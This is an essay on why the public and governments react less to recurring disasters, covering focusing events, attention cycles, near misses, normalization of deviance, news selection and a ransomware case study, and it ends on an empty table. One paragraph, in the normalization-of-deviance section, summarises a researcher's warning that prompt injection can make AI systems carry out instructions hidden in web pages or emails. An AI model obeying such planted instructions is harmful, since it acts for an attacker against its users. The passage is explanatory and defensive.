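# Crisis Habituation and the Normalization of Recurring Disasters

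## What does it mean for a crisis to become routine?

Crisis habituation is the weakening of public and political reactions to a type of disaster as it recurs. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how disasters push governments to act, but most of their work concerns single events, such as an oil spill, a reactor accident, or a terrorist attack, rather than a series. Habituation matters because governments often pass laws or sign treaties only after something has gone badly wrong. Some harms, such as ransomware, floods, epidemics, and lately incidents caused by AI systems, recur at moderate severity. If people stop being alarmed by them, these events may no longer prompt reform.

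In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and fouled a wilderness coast with oil. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for years without result. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the spill broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and releasing more than ten times as much oil, but Congress passed no comparable law. Congress may have had less to do because the 1990 act was already in force, so the lack of a new law is weak evidence that Americans had become used to oil spills. The 2010 spill also dominated the news for months, which suggests that people did not treat it as routine.

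### Focusing events and the problem of rarity

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He applied it to crises and disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) proposes limiting the term to crises and disasters, because symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place.

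Kingdon argued that such an event matters because it can open a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. He described these as three separate streams that advocates, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, try to join while the window is open. The model has been very influential, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress drew on existing proposals. It passed the USA Patriot Act more than a year before the official commission of inquiry began work, and Birkland observes that many of the act's provisions had long been on the wish list of the political right.

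In 1997, Birkland tightened the definition of a focusing event so that he could use it for measurement. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, harms a definable place or community or reveals that greater harm is possible there, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will focus, so he looked for effects over the next two years.

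Birkland defines focusing events as "relatively rare." Read strictly, this excludes the thirtieth ransomware attack on a hospital, so findings about focusing events do not apply to it. The attack would qualify if "rare" meant rare compared with ordinary news, but it would still be unlikely to influence policy in the way Birkland originally described. He reasoned that a disaster brings new information about causes and remedies into a debate, and that officials learn from it that existing policy has failed. He now thinks that in a field where such events are common, one more is unlikely to add much. Some details may be new, but the people who work on the problem can absorb them without rethinking anything. He also suggests, more tentatively, that when an event does make a problem clearer, opponents of change may resist more strongly, and he offers American school shootings as a possible case.

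Where a disaster happens also affects whether people see it as routine. Birkland argues that the *Exxon Valdez* spill shocked people partly because it happened in Alaska, and that in an industrialised area it might have passed for "just another of a long series of insults on the environment". This is plausible, but he does not test it by comparing the spill with a similar one elsewhere.

Kingdon's account can also support the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*), and where disasters recur, the next opportunity comes sooner. He also thought that two accidents close together could look like a trend where one looked like a fluke. In his account, issues reach the agenda through indicators, such as crime rates or unemployment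 figures, as well as through events. A type of disaster that happens every month presumably comes to be treated less as an event and more as an indicator. Kingdon held that indicators usually need an extra push before officials attend to them, which would make reform harder. But DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between events and indicators, and note that fast-mounting figures can force an issue onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does.

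### Why attention fades

Downs (1972) gave the best-known account of fading interest in *Up and Down with Ecology*. It is older than Kingdon's and starts from a problem rather than an event. Downs argued that American public interest in domestic problems rises and falls in a fairly regular sequence, the issue-attention cycle, that has little to do with whether the problem is getting worse. He claimed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices them than when it does.

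Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the harm exists and may alarm some experts, but few others have noticed it. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, draws public attention to the problem and politicians promise to solve it soon. In the third stage, people realize that a real solution would cost a great deal of money and take something away from large groups who benefit from things as they are. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars, which millions of people want to keep. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people lose heart, others find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored, while a newer issue enters its own stage of alarmed discovery. In the long last stage, interest revives only occasionally, but the problem still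 gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it, because programmes and agencies founded during the excitement tend to survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that they generally share three characteristics to some degree. First, most people do not suffer from the problem themselves; it usually affects less than 15 per cent of the population. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is, as happened when the riots were no longer on the nightly news. Many recurring disasters fit the first two descriptions reasonably well but differ on the third, since each new flood or cyberattack brings fresh drama, at least for a while.

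People often use Downs's issue-attention cycle to explain habituation, though he did not write about habituation. The cycle needs only one burst of alarm, so it does not require a second riot to get less notice than the first. Of his three reasons for declining interest, only boredom resembles habituation. The other two come from learning what a solution would require. So when a later disaster meets a weaker response, the public may be as shocked as before but more aware of what a solution would require.

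His main example, the environment, roughly followed the predicted path. By January 1996, only 12 per cent of Americans polled by Roper named air and water pollution among their main concerns, against 47 per cent for crime, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment*. Yet over the same decades environmental concern had spread from a few people to nearly everyone, so a single measure of "interest" would have missed part of what happened.

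### What stays behind

Downs had based the issue-attention cycle on his impression of public debate. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for it in data. They also noted that Downs had left it unclear whether government acts before interest fades. If it does, the public's excitement leads to an agency with a budget, staff and clients, and the agency remains when people move on to something else.

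Researchers used the US government's official manual to code 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Each change was an initiation (a new body), a succession (one body replacing another with a similar task) or a termination. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, the environment in the 1970s. Activity fell after the peak but, in the areas where they could compare the two periods, averaged 66 per cent higher than before it. Much of this later activity involved repairing existing bodies. In commerce, successions rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating bodies quickly, to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

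The 66 per cent figure is weaker than it sounds. Peters and Hogwood name five areas with markedly higher activity after the peak. One is transport, where their table gives 17 per cent of all changes to the 1950s and 19 per cent to a final "decade" that covers twelve and a half years. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, is not among the five and shows no rise. Peters and Hogwood also concede that a reorganised agency is not necessarily more effective. The data do support Downs's more modest claim that government rarely forgets a problem completely once it has set up an office to deal with it.

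They then compared their peaks with 79 Gallup polls, taken between 1935 and 1981, that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Public concern and organisational change peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, and organisational change peaked a decade later in four. Government moved first only in welfare. A surge of concern may be over in two years, so comparing decades reveals little about how quickly governments respond. Peters and Hogwood also exempted one class of problem from the cycle. The Second World War, for example, could not fade from view just because people found it tedious, since a large enough harm holds attention for as long as it continues.

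### Five outcomes

An event's political force is its power to change any of five things, and it can change one of them without touching the next.

- **Attention** is how much people notice the event. Researchers often count news stories.
- **Opinion** is what people come to think, for instance whether they rank the problem among the most important.
- **The official agenda** is what legislators and ministers actually take up. For the United States, DeLeo and colleagues count entries in the *Congressional Record*.
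- **Law** covers statutes and binding rules.
- **International commitment** covers treaties and other undertakings between states.

School shootings easily get through the first of these and often reach the third, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. Birkland found that after the Columbine shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress acted within its powers, with harsher penalties and money for school security. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) examines the general question of why some proposals reach an agenda but are not adopted. Even a new law may change little, since many post-disaster statutes just send more money to existing programmes.

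People can also credit an event with changes that were coming anyway. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that American civilian nuclear power was for practical purposes dead by 1974, although many people believe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor finished it off.

International commitment is probably the hardest of the five to obtain, because several governments have to draw compatible lessons at about the same time. They largely did so after September 11, and aviation security changed worldwide. The Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened the debate about nuclear power in Japan, the United States and Europe, but countries reached different conclusions.

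### Telling habituation from its look-alikes

A smaller reaction to a later disaster is easy to find. Calling it habituation means ruling out some duller explanations.

A recurring disaster may get less attention because it does less harm. A flood that kills five people where an earlier one killed five hundred ought to get fewer headlines. Peters and Hogwood call the extreme case "problem exhaustion", as when some defence bodies closed after the Second World War and the Korean War because they were no longer needed.

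Other news may have crowded the event out. Governments and newspaper readers have limited attention, and a disaster that falls in the week of an election or the outbreak of a war would have struggled to get much of it even if it had been the first of its kind.

The hopeful reading of the Deepwater Horizon case is that institutions may now deal with the problem quietly. To anyone who counts only speeches and new statutes, this looks the same as indifference. Better evidence is what agencies spend and enforce, and whether the damage is shrinking.

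A tenth disaster that leads to no new law does not necessarily show that the public has become habituated, because the first may not have led to one either. Most disasters get a burst of coverage and no reform, but people tend to remember the exceptions. The *Exxon Valdez* was far from the first oil spill, yet people compare other spills to it because it led to a law. If a comparison starts with the most consequential event, later ones will seem to have achieved less, whether or not the public has changed.

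The test for habituation is whether later disasters draw a smaller reaction for the same harm. Suppose a flood kills 50 people and gets 200 news stories, and some years later another kills 50 and gets 120. If competing news doesn't explain the drop, it is habituation in attention. If the later flood killed only 30 people, both floods got four stories per death, and the drop reflects the smaller toll. Real disasters seldom do equal harm, so researchers have to adjust for size. Birkland did this with deaths, property damage and the number of people an event might affect. DeLeo and colleagues related quarterly counts of *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries, from 1995 to 2020, to the number of cases in successive disease outbreaks. Adding a term for each outbreak's place in the sequence would make such a model a direct test of habituation.

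A second disaster as bad as the first may lead to no new laws because the first already led to the ones that were needed. Comparing the legislative responses is therefore fair only if the second disaster exposed a gap in the existing rules. Even a fair comparison that shows a decline does not establish its cause. News coverage, for example, could fall because editors drop a stale story or because readers have come to expect the worst.

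## Why does a repeated shock get less notice than the first?

Psychologists, sociologists and economists have offered at least five reasons why a second flood might get fewer headlines than the first, even when it does as much damage and no rival story explains the gap. Most of them were not studying series of disasters, so their explanations have to be adapted, and some fit better than others.

### Diminishing sensitivity

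In the nineteenth century E. H. Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it is large enough in proportion to what is already there. One extra voice is obvious in a quiet room and inaudible in a crowd. Gustav Fechner turned this into a formula in which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. In the twentieth century the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that a power function fitted better:

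ψ = kφ^β

Here φ is the size of the stimulus, ψ is how large it feels, and k is a constant. When the exponent β is below 1, each equal addition to the stimulus feels smaller than the one before. Some studies of brightness put β at 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested whether people value lives in the same way. They cite an earlier experiment on how people perceive the death tolls of wars, in which β was 0.32. On that curve, the first 100 deaths weigh about fifteen times as much as the 100 that raise a toll from 1,000 to 1,100. When the experimenters presented the same losses as deaths per day instead of per war, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

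One set of studies used a crisis then in the news, the flight of more than a million Rwandans into Zaire in 1994. In one study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to a refugee camp. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93 per cent of the time and to the large ones 59 per cent.

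Students marked the plane down in large camps just as much when the camp already had nearly enough clean water as when it had almost none. This suggests that they weren't preferring small camps because disease spreads more easily in a large one or because a crowd might riot over scarce water. Those could be good reasons, but students with those worries should have marked the plane down most in the large camps with almost no clean water.

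Another study suggests the effect is fragile. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 165 students how many people a disease had killed in the past year and asked how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher number for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments with the number of lives each would save listed side by side, most favoured whichever saved more people, and only about 16 per cent went by the proportion saved.

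The curve describes how people react to the size of a single tragedy. It can explain reactions to a series only if people keep a running total, so that the fifth flood starts high on the curve, where the fourth left off. If they start again from zero each time, a fifth flood that kills 50 people should feel as bad as a first flood that killed 50. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) applies prospect theory, a model of choice under uncertainty, to human lives. In that theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point, so the curve predicts little about recurring disasters unless we know where people put that point.

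Repetition might also matter even if people don't keep a running total of deaths. According to an article from the British Academy, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so small tolls are easy to tell apart and large ones blur together. A medium-sized disaster should therefore seem very shocking in Britain, where mass deaths are rare, and presumably less so in a country that often suffers them. This is a prediction from a model, and supporting it would require comparing real reactions across countries.

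### The moving baseline

If people judge an event against others they have seen, their idea of a normal year should shift as they see more events. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, sent between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that mentioned the weather in each county each week.

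For each county and each week of the year, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference. Because the climate has since changed by different amounts in different places and seasons, they could compare weeks that were equally unusual by 1980s standards in counties that had or had not recently had several such years. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

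Unusual weather gets people talking, but only for a while. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first. In counties that had been through such weeks for more than five years in a row, it drew none. Unusual heat lost its interest even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From these results, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people seemed to be using:

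B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is how far the temperature departed from the reference two years ago, T₃ is how far it departed three years ago, and so on. The weights w add up to one. Weather from two to four years ago counts most, and weather from more than eight years ago has no effect.

The researchers also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, to check whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because they had adapted to it, for example by buying better coats. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This comes close to meeting the test for habituation, since people gave the weather less notice while its effect on them stayed about the same.

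Moore and colleagues then applied the formula to 40 runs of a climate model under a high-emissions scenario. American temperatures rise enormously over the twenty-first century relative to a fixed period, but stay only slightly above normal when measured from the moving baseline. The weather is cooler than people would expect in an average of 26 per cent of years.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to disasters. The data cover average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are more memorable and so harder to normalize. The result for heat also weakens when they include dry places. Tweets about the weather measure attention, but they are weak evidence of what people want from government. A preliminary test linked belief in climate change to temperatures relative to the moving baseline, but the researchers say this link needs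 more study.

The formula also has a more hopeful implication, which the paper does not discuss. If people forget what happened more than eight years ago, the same shock should become remarkable again after a quiet decade. Habituation of this kind would depend on how closely the events follow one another, and a type of disaster that struck once in a generation would never become normal.

### Near misses

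Many events in a series do little or no damage. A hurricane turns away at the last moment, or a bomb fails to go off. People often feel safer after such a near miss, though they could take it as a warning.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure by luck. Raters scored the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed received a significantly different rating. In a second set of experiments, people who knew of a near miss then chose riskier options than people who did not.

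Participants felt that the risk had fallen, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate might have been reasonable, since surviving a danger unharmed is evidence about how dangerous it is, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that it didn't explain the participants' choices. The researchers speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other.

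The effect also appears with natural hazards, even among experts. The press-release service Newswise describes a follow-up in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin gave members of the public and professional risk analysts a choice of flood insurance. Those with a past near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none. In a second test, they were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

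The effect of a near miss depends on whether people see it as a disaster they avoided or one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, another about one with obvious signs of harm, and a third about neither. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves. It seems to have made them more optimistic in general, since their appetite for risk stayed the same. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when people become complacent and when they act, using the examples of a family home, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig, each in the path of a storm.

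People also differ in how they tend to interpret such events. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that partly predicted how someone would react to a new near miss.

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining what they would do, but a field study examined real decisions. In 1996, many South Carolina residents evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in how residents responded to Hurricane Fran later that year. They found none, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

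The experiments also involve events that did not harm the person deciding, whereas most recurring disasters harm someone. But a ransomware attack that closes one hospital is in a sense a near miss for every other hospital the attackers could have chosen. If administrators at those hospitals see it as a resilient near miss, each new attack would reassure them a little. This seems to me a plausible explanation of how people far from a disaster get used to it, but Dillon and her colleagues have not tested it.

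### Normalization of deviance

A laboratory near miss happens once, to one person, but inside an organisation the same warning sign may appear many times, and the people who see it have to write something about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the cold morning of 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

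The cause was a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, which returned safely. Each time, engineers and managers at NASA and at the company that made the boosters examined the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each judgement became the starting point for the next, so they came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

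Vaughan thought that the people involved mostly followed NASA's own procedures, which makes her account more troubling than the frequent retelling in which managers cut corners and got away with it for a time. To insiders, each step looked like a small extension of a decision that colleagues had already reviewed. An outsider comparing the first flight with the last would have noticed how far the standard had moved.

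This is the same process as a moving baseline, except that an institution records the baseline in documents. A citizen's sense of normal weather fades after about eight years, while a written standard stays until someone rewrites it. Staff can inherit a relaxed rule without knowing that anyone relaxed it.

The theory's weakness is that it rests largely on evidence from organisations that later had a disaster. Some organisations probably accept small departures from the rules for decades and are right to, because the original rules were too strict. To find out how often normalization leads to catastrophe, researchers would also have to study organisations where nothing went wrong, and those rarely attract inquiries.

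The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to companies that sell AI systems. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads, and the system may carry them out. Engineers call this prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems take increasingly consequential actions based on such material, and that because nothing bad happens most of the time, they gradually drop human checks and mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. Willison had been worrying about whether anyone would care about the flaw before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. Rehberger argues by analogy, and showing that companies are really drifting as NASA did would take records of their internal decisions.

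### What editors choose

Most people learn of most disasters from the news, so the public mostly reacts to the ones editors choose to cover. Journalists value novelty, and a tenth flood is less novel than a first. That preference would be enough to explain a fall in coverage, even if the audience's feelings had not changed.

The evidence on how editors treat repeated disasters is less clear. The most thorough study, Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10 per cent of them on the evening news, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent.

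They wanted to know whether news coverage causes relief. Comparing coverage with relief would not answer that, because a worse disaster is more likely to get both. So they looked for something that affects the news but is unrelated to how bad a foreign disaster is, and chose the Olympic Games. They also built a more general measure, "news pressure", from the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories each day. News pressure reached its 1995 high, 16 and a half minutes, on the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict.

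Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 per cent less likely to make the news and about 6 per cent less likely to receive American relief. When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Games needs three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

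The paper's opening example compares two storms in India. One killed about 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, the day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks ignored the storm, the ambassador made no declaration, and the victims got no relief from the US government.

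Rival news could just as easily have crowded out the 1998 storm, so this is not habituation. Repetition made the school shooting more newsworthy. The networks covered it heavily because it came a month after the one at Columbine.

Eisensee and Strömberg found the same pattern when they tested for "disaster fatigue" in the media. The networks were around 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on a different continent, within the previous three days, whereas fatigue would have made coverage less likely. A running story may give editors a reason to add a related one. However, a three-day window is too short to show how editors treat the fifth flood in two years. The data also come from an era of half-hour broadcasts, when each story took time from another. News websites can carry more stories, although their readers don't have more time to read them.

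Editors also strongly prefer some kinds of disaster to others. The networks covered around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that for every person who dies in a volcanic disaster, nearly 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage. Slow disasters offer few dramatic moments to film. A sudden harm that recurs often enough may start to look like a slow one, with no single day on which it became news. Its coverage could then fall towards that of droughts, however many people it harmed.

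### Is it compassion fatigue?

When donations fall or a famine gets little coverage, aid workers and journalists often blame compassion fatigue. The term first described exhaustion among nurses and other carers. Applied to the public, it means that people have seen so much suffering that they have little sympathy left.

Hardly anyone measures sympathy itself. People usually infer fatigue from a fall in giving or coverage, then use it to explain that fall. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to follow the same people through a series of equally harmful disasters and record what they saw, how they felt and whether they helped. They would also need to show that sympathy faded before helping did. Donations after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami rose with television coverage and showed signs of donor fatigue, but the response to a single disaster would be expected to fade anyway.

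Psychologists have good evidence for a similarly named effect, compassion fade. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews experiments in which compassion levels off, and sometimes falls, as the number of victims rises. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, observes that people will go to great lengths to rescue "the one" but become indifferent when that person is "one of many". This effect depends on the number of victims and can occur the first time someone hears about a problem, so it cannot be a form of tiredness.

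Other results are hard to explain by a shortage of sympathy. In the experiment on disease treatments, most students stopped discounting lives in large tragedies once they saw the numbers side by side. If they had run out of compassion, seeing the numbers that way would not have restored it. Moore and colleagues found that people kept feeling worse in extreme weather long after they stopped talking about it. And a large part of the public's indifference to foreign disasters needs no psychological explanation, because people never heard about those disasters.

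Some people do become emotionally exhausted by disaster. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed Hiroshima survivors and heard that they had very quickly "ceased to feel". Lifton called this psychic numbing, and it may have protected survivors and rescue workers from what they went through. Something like it could affect nurses in a long epidemic, or a town that floods every spring. COVID-19 deaths are an obvious place to look for it among the wider public. But these cases are weak evidence that people who watch the news from another continent are exhausted in the same way.

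Of the five mechanisms, I think the moving baseline explains most of what people call compassion fatigue among the general public. It predicts that people will notice repeated shocks less without becoming less distressed by them, which is what Moore and colleagues observed. But their subjects were reacting to their own discomfort, not the suffering of strangers, so this is only the best available guess. News selection probably explains much of the rest, especially the swings in giving from one disaster to the next, which are too quick to come from a gradual loss of feeling.

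### Citizens, editors and officials

Moore and colleagues measured the moving baseline in ordinary people's posts, so it mainly describes citizens. Near misses affect anyone who decides how much protection to buy, and the results for NASA staff and risk analysts suggest that this includes officials. Normalization of deviance happens inside organisations, so it affects the engineers, managers and regulators who would otherwise be the first to raise the alarm, and the public may hear nothing until something fails.

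Experiments have found diminishing sensitivity in students, who in some cases were playing officials. Eisensee and Strömberg's figures suggest that it affects real officials and editors too. In their data, a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chances of news coverage and of American relief by about ten percentage points each. Going from 100 deaths to 1,000 therefore made as much difference as going from 1,000 to 10,000. They chose a logarithmic scale for deaths in advance, so the figures show only that such a curve is a reasonable summary of what officials did.

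Editors choose the news, but their choices quickly affect officials. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest several ways a broadcast could lead to aid. Viewers might press their representatives to help, or the coverage might make Americans care about the disaster. Politicians might want the good publicity, or an ambassador might take the coverage as a sign that Americans already care. The data do not show which of these matters most. The first two would be weaker if citizens had become used to a type of disaster, but in the other two, officials might respond to the news whatever the public felt.

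The effect of news coverage on relief depends on how severe the disaster is. Some disasters are so large that relief is certain, as it was after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, and many are so small that nobody would send any. Across all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For those in the middle, which make the news only when little else is happening, the estimated increase is around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Losing notice should therefore weaken the political force of moderate disasters most, and those that recur have the most chances to lose notice.

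## Have repeated ransomware attacks lost their power to move governments?

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Many gangs now also steal the data and threaten to publish it, and some skip the locking.

Ransomware attacks happen every day, and a run of them in 2021 plainly moved a government to act, so they make a good test of habituation. Earlier attacks had also been large. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and by 2019 gangs had locked the computers of several American cities, including Atlanta and Baltimore. If each attack simply dulled people to the next, the 2021 attacks should have drawn little response.

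### The wave of 2021

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, whose pipe carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, found a ransom note on its office network. A gang called DarkSide had got in through an old account that needed only a password. The gang hadn't reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the line down for about five days as a precaution. Drivers panicked, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, most of which the Justice Department later recovered. Within two months other gangs had disrupted Ireland's health service, the meat company JBS and up to 1,500 businesses that depended on software from Kaseya.

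On 12 May President Biden signed an executive order setting security standards for federal agencies and the companies that sell them software. His staff had been working on it since the discovery of SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that entered federal agencies through a tampered software update. That gave the administration a ready proposal, which Kingdon thought a policy window needs. The order did little for pipelines, which are mostly privately owned, so the Transportation Security Administration separately ordered their operators to report attacks within 12 hours. The agency has since renewed its pipeline order, and in November 2024 it proposed making its pipeline rules permanent.

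In Geneva in June 2021, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he wanted Russian hackers to leave alone. He called Putin three weeks later, after the Kaseya attack. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, the gang behind that attack, and an American official said one of them was also responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the co-operation stopped. Because the war ended it, its failure doesn't show whether anyone had grown used to ransomware.

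The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has lasted longer. The White House launched it in October 2021 with about 30 countries, and by its 2024 meeting it had 68 members. They share intelligence and train one another's police, and in 2023 most members pledged that their national governments would not pay ransoms. None of this is legally binding, and Russia has never been a member.

The most concrete result of the wave is an American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial, made more urgent by fear of cyberattacks linked to the war in Ukraine. Congress passed the law in March 2022, ten months after Colonial and after at least two other alarms, so it looks as much like a response to accumulated alarms as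 to a single focusing event.

Progress since then has been slow. The act told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which guards federal civilian networks, to write the detailed rule. Under the agency's proposal, companies would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA estimated that this would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The agency published the proposal in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and its own target of September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still there on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report anything in the meantime. The rule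 is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly six years after the attack on Colonial, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

The delay has more obvious explanations than habituation. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, and a shutdown of CISA's parent department disrupted the timetable. The comments resemble the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people discover what a remedy will cost them. But the attacks that continued in the meantime did not speed up the rule.

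### Costlier attacks, smaller laws

In February 2024 a gang locked the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes a large share of American medical claims. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, put its total costs at around $3 billion, and eventually found that the attackers had taken data on about 190 million people. This was a far bigger disaster than the Colonial Pipeline attack by almost any measure except disruption to fuel supplies.

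In response, Medicare advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and doctors, the health department opened an investigation, and senators questioned UnitedHealth's chief executive. In December the department proposed stricter security rules for the whole industry. Two senators introduced a bill to set minimum standards, but Congress did not pass it.

In 2025 the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after an attack that it expected to reduce its profit by about £300 million. In September an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, though the company did not confirm that it was ransomware. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates such events for insurers, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. The government guaranteed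 a loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover, and in November it introduced a bill to tighten security rules for essential services. Ministers had promised that bill in July 2024, before either attack.

The large 2026 attack that most resembled these was on Canvas, a teaching platform that the American company Instructure sells to schools and universities. A gang called ShinyHunters broke in during late April. On 7 May it defaced the login pages of roughly 330 institutions, and Canvas went offline at many colleges during final exams. Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner reaches ‘agreement’ with threat actors after data breach* reports that Instructure then made a deal in which the gang supposedly returned and destroyed the data. Instructure has not said whether it paid, though a ransomware negotiator quoted in IDM's *Instructure Strikes Deal with Canvas Hackers over Stolen Data* thought it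 fair to conclude that it had.

The harm is hard to measure. The gang claimed to have data on 275 million people, but nobody has verified that figure. Public filings confirm about 18,400, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*. The breach affected more than 150 British universities and colleges, but Scroxton (2026) found in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* that little harm followed. A US House committee asked Canvas's parent company for a briefing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Canvas Parent Company Reaches Agreement With Hackers Behind Massive Breach*.

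| Attack | Harm | News coverage | Government action within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
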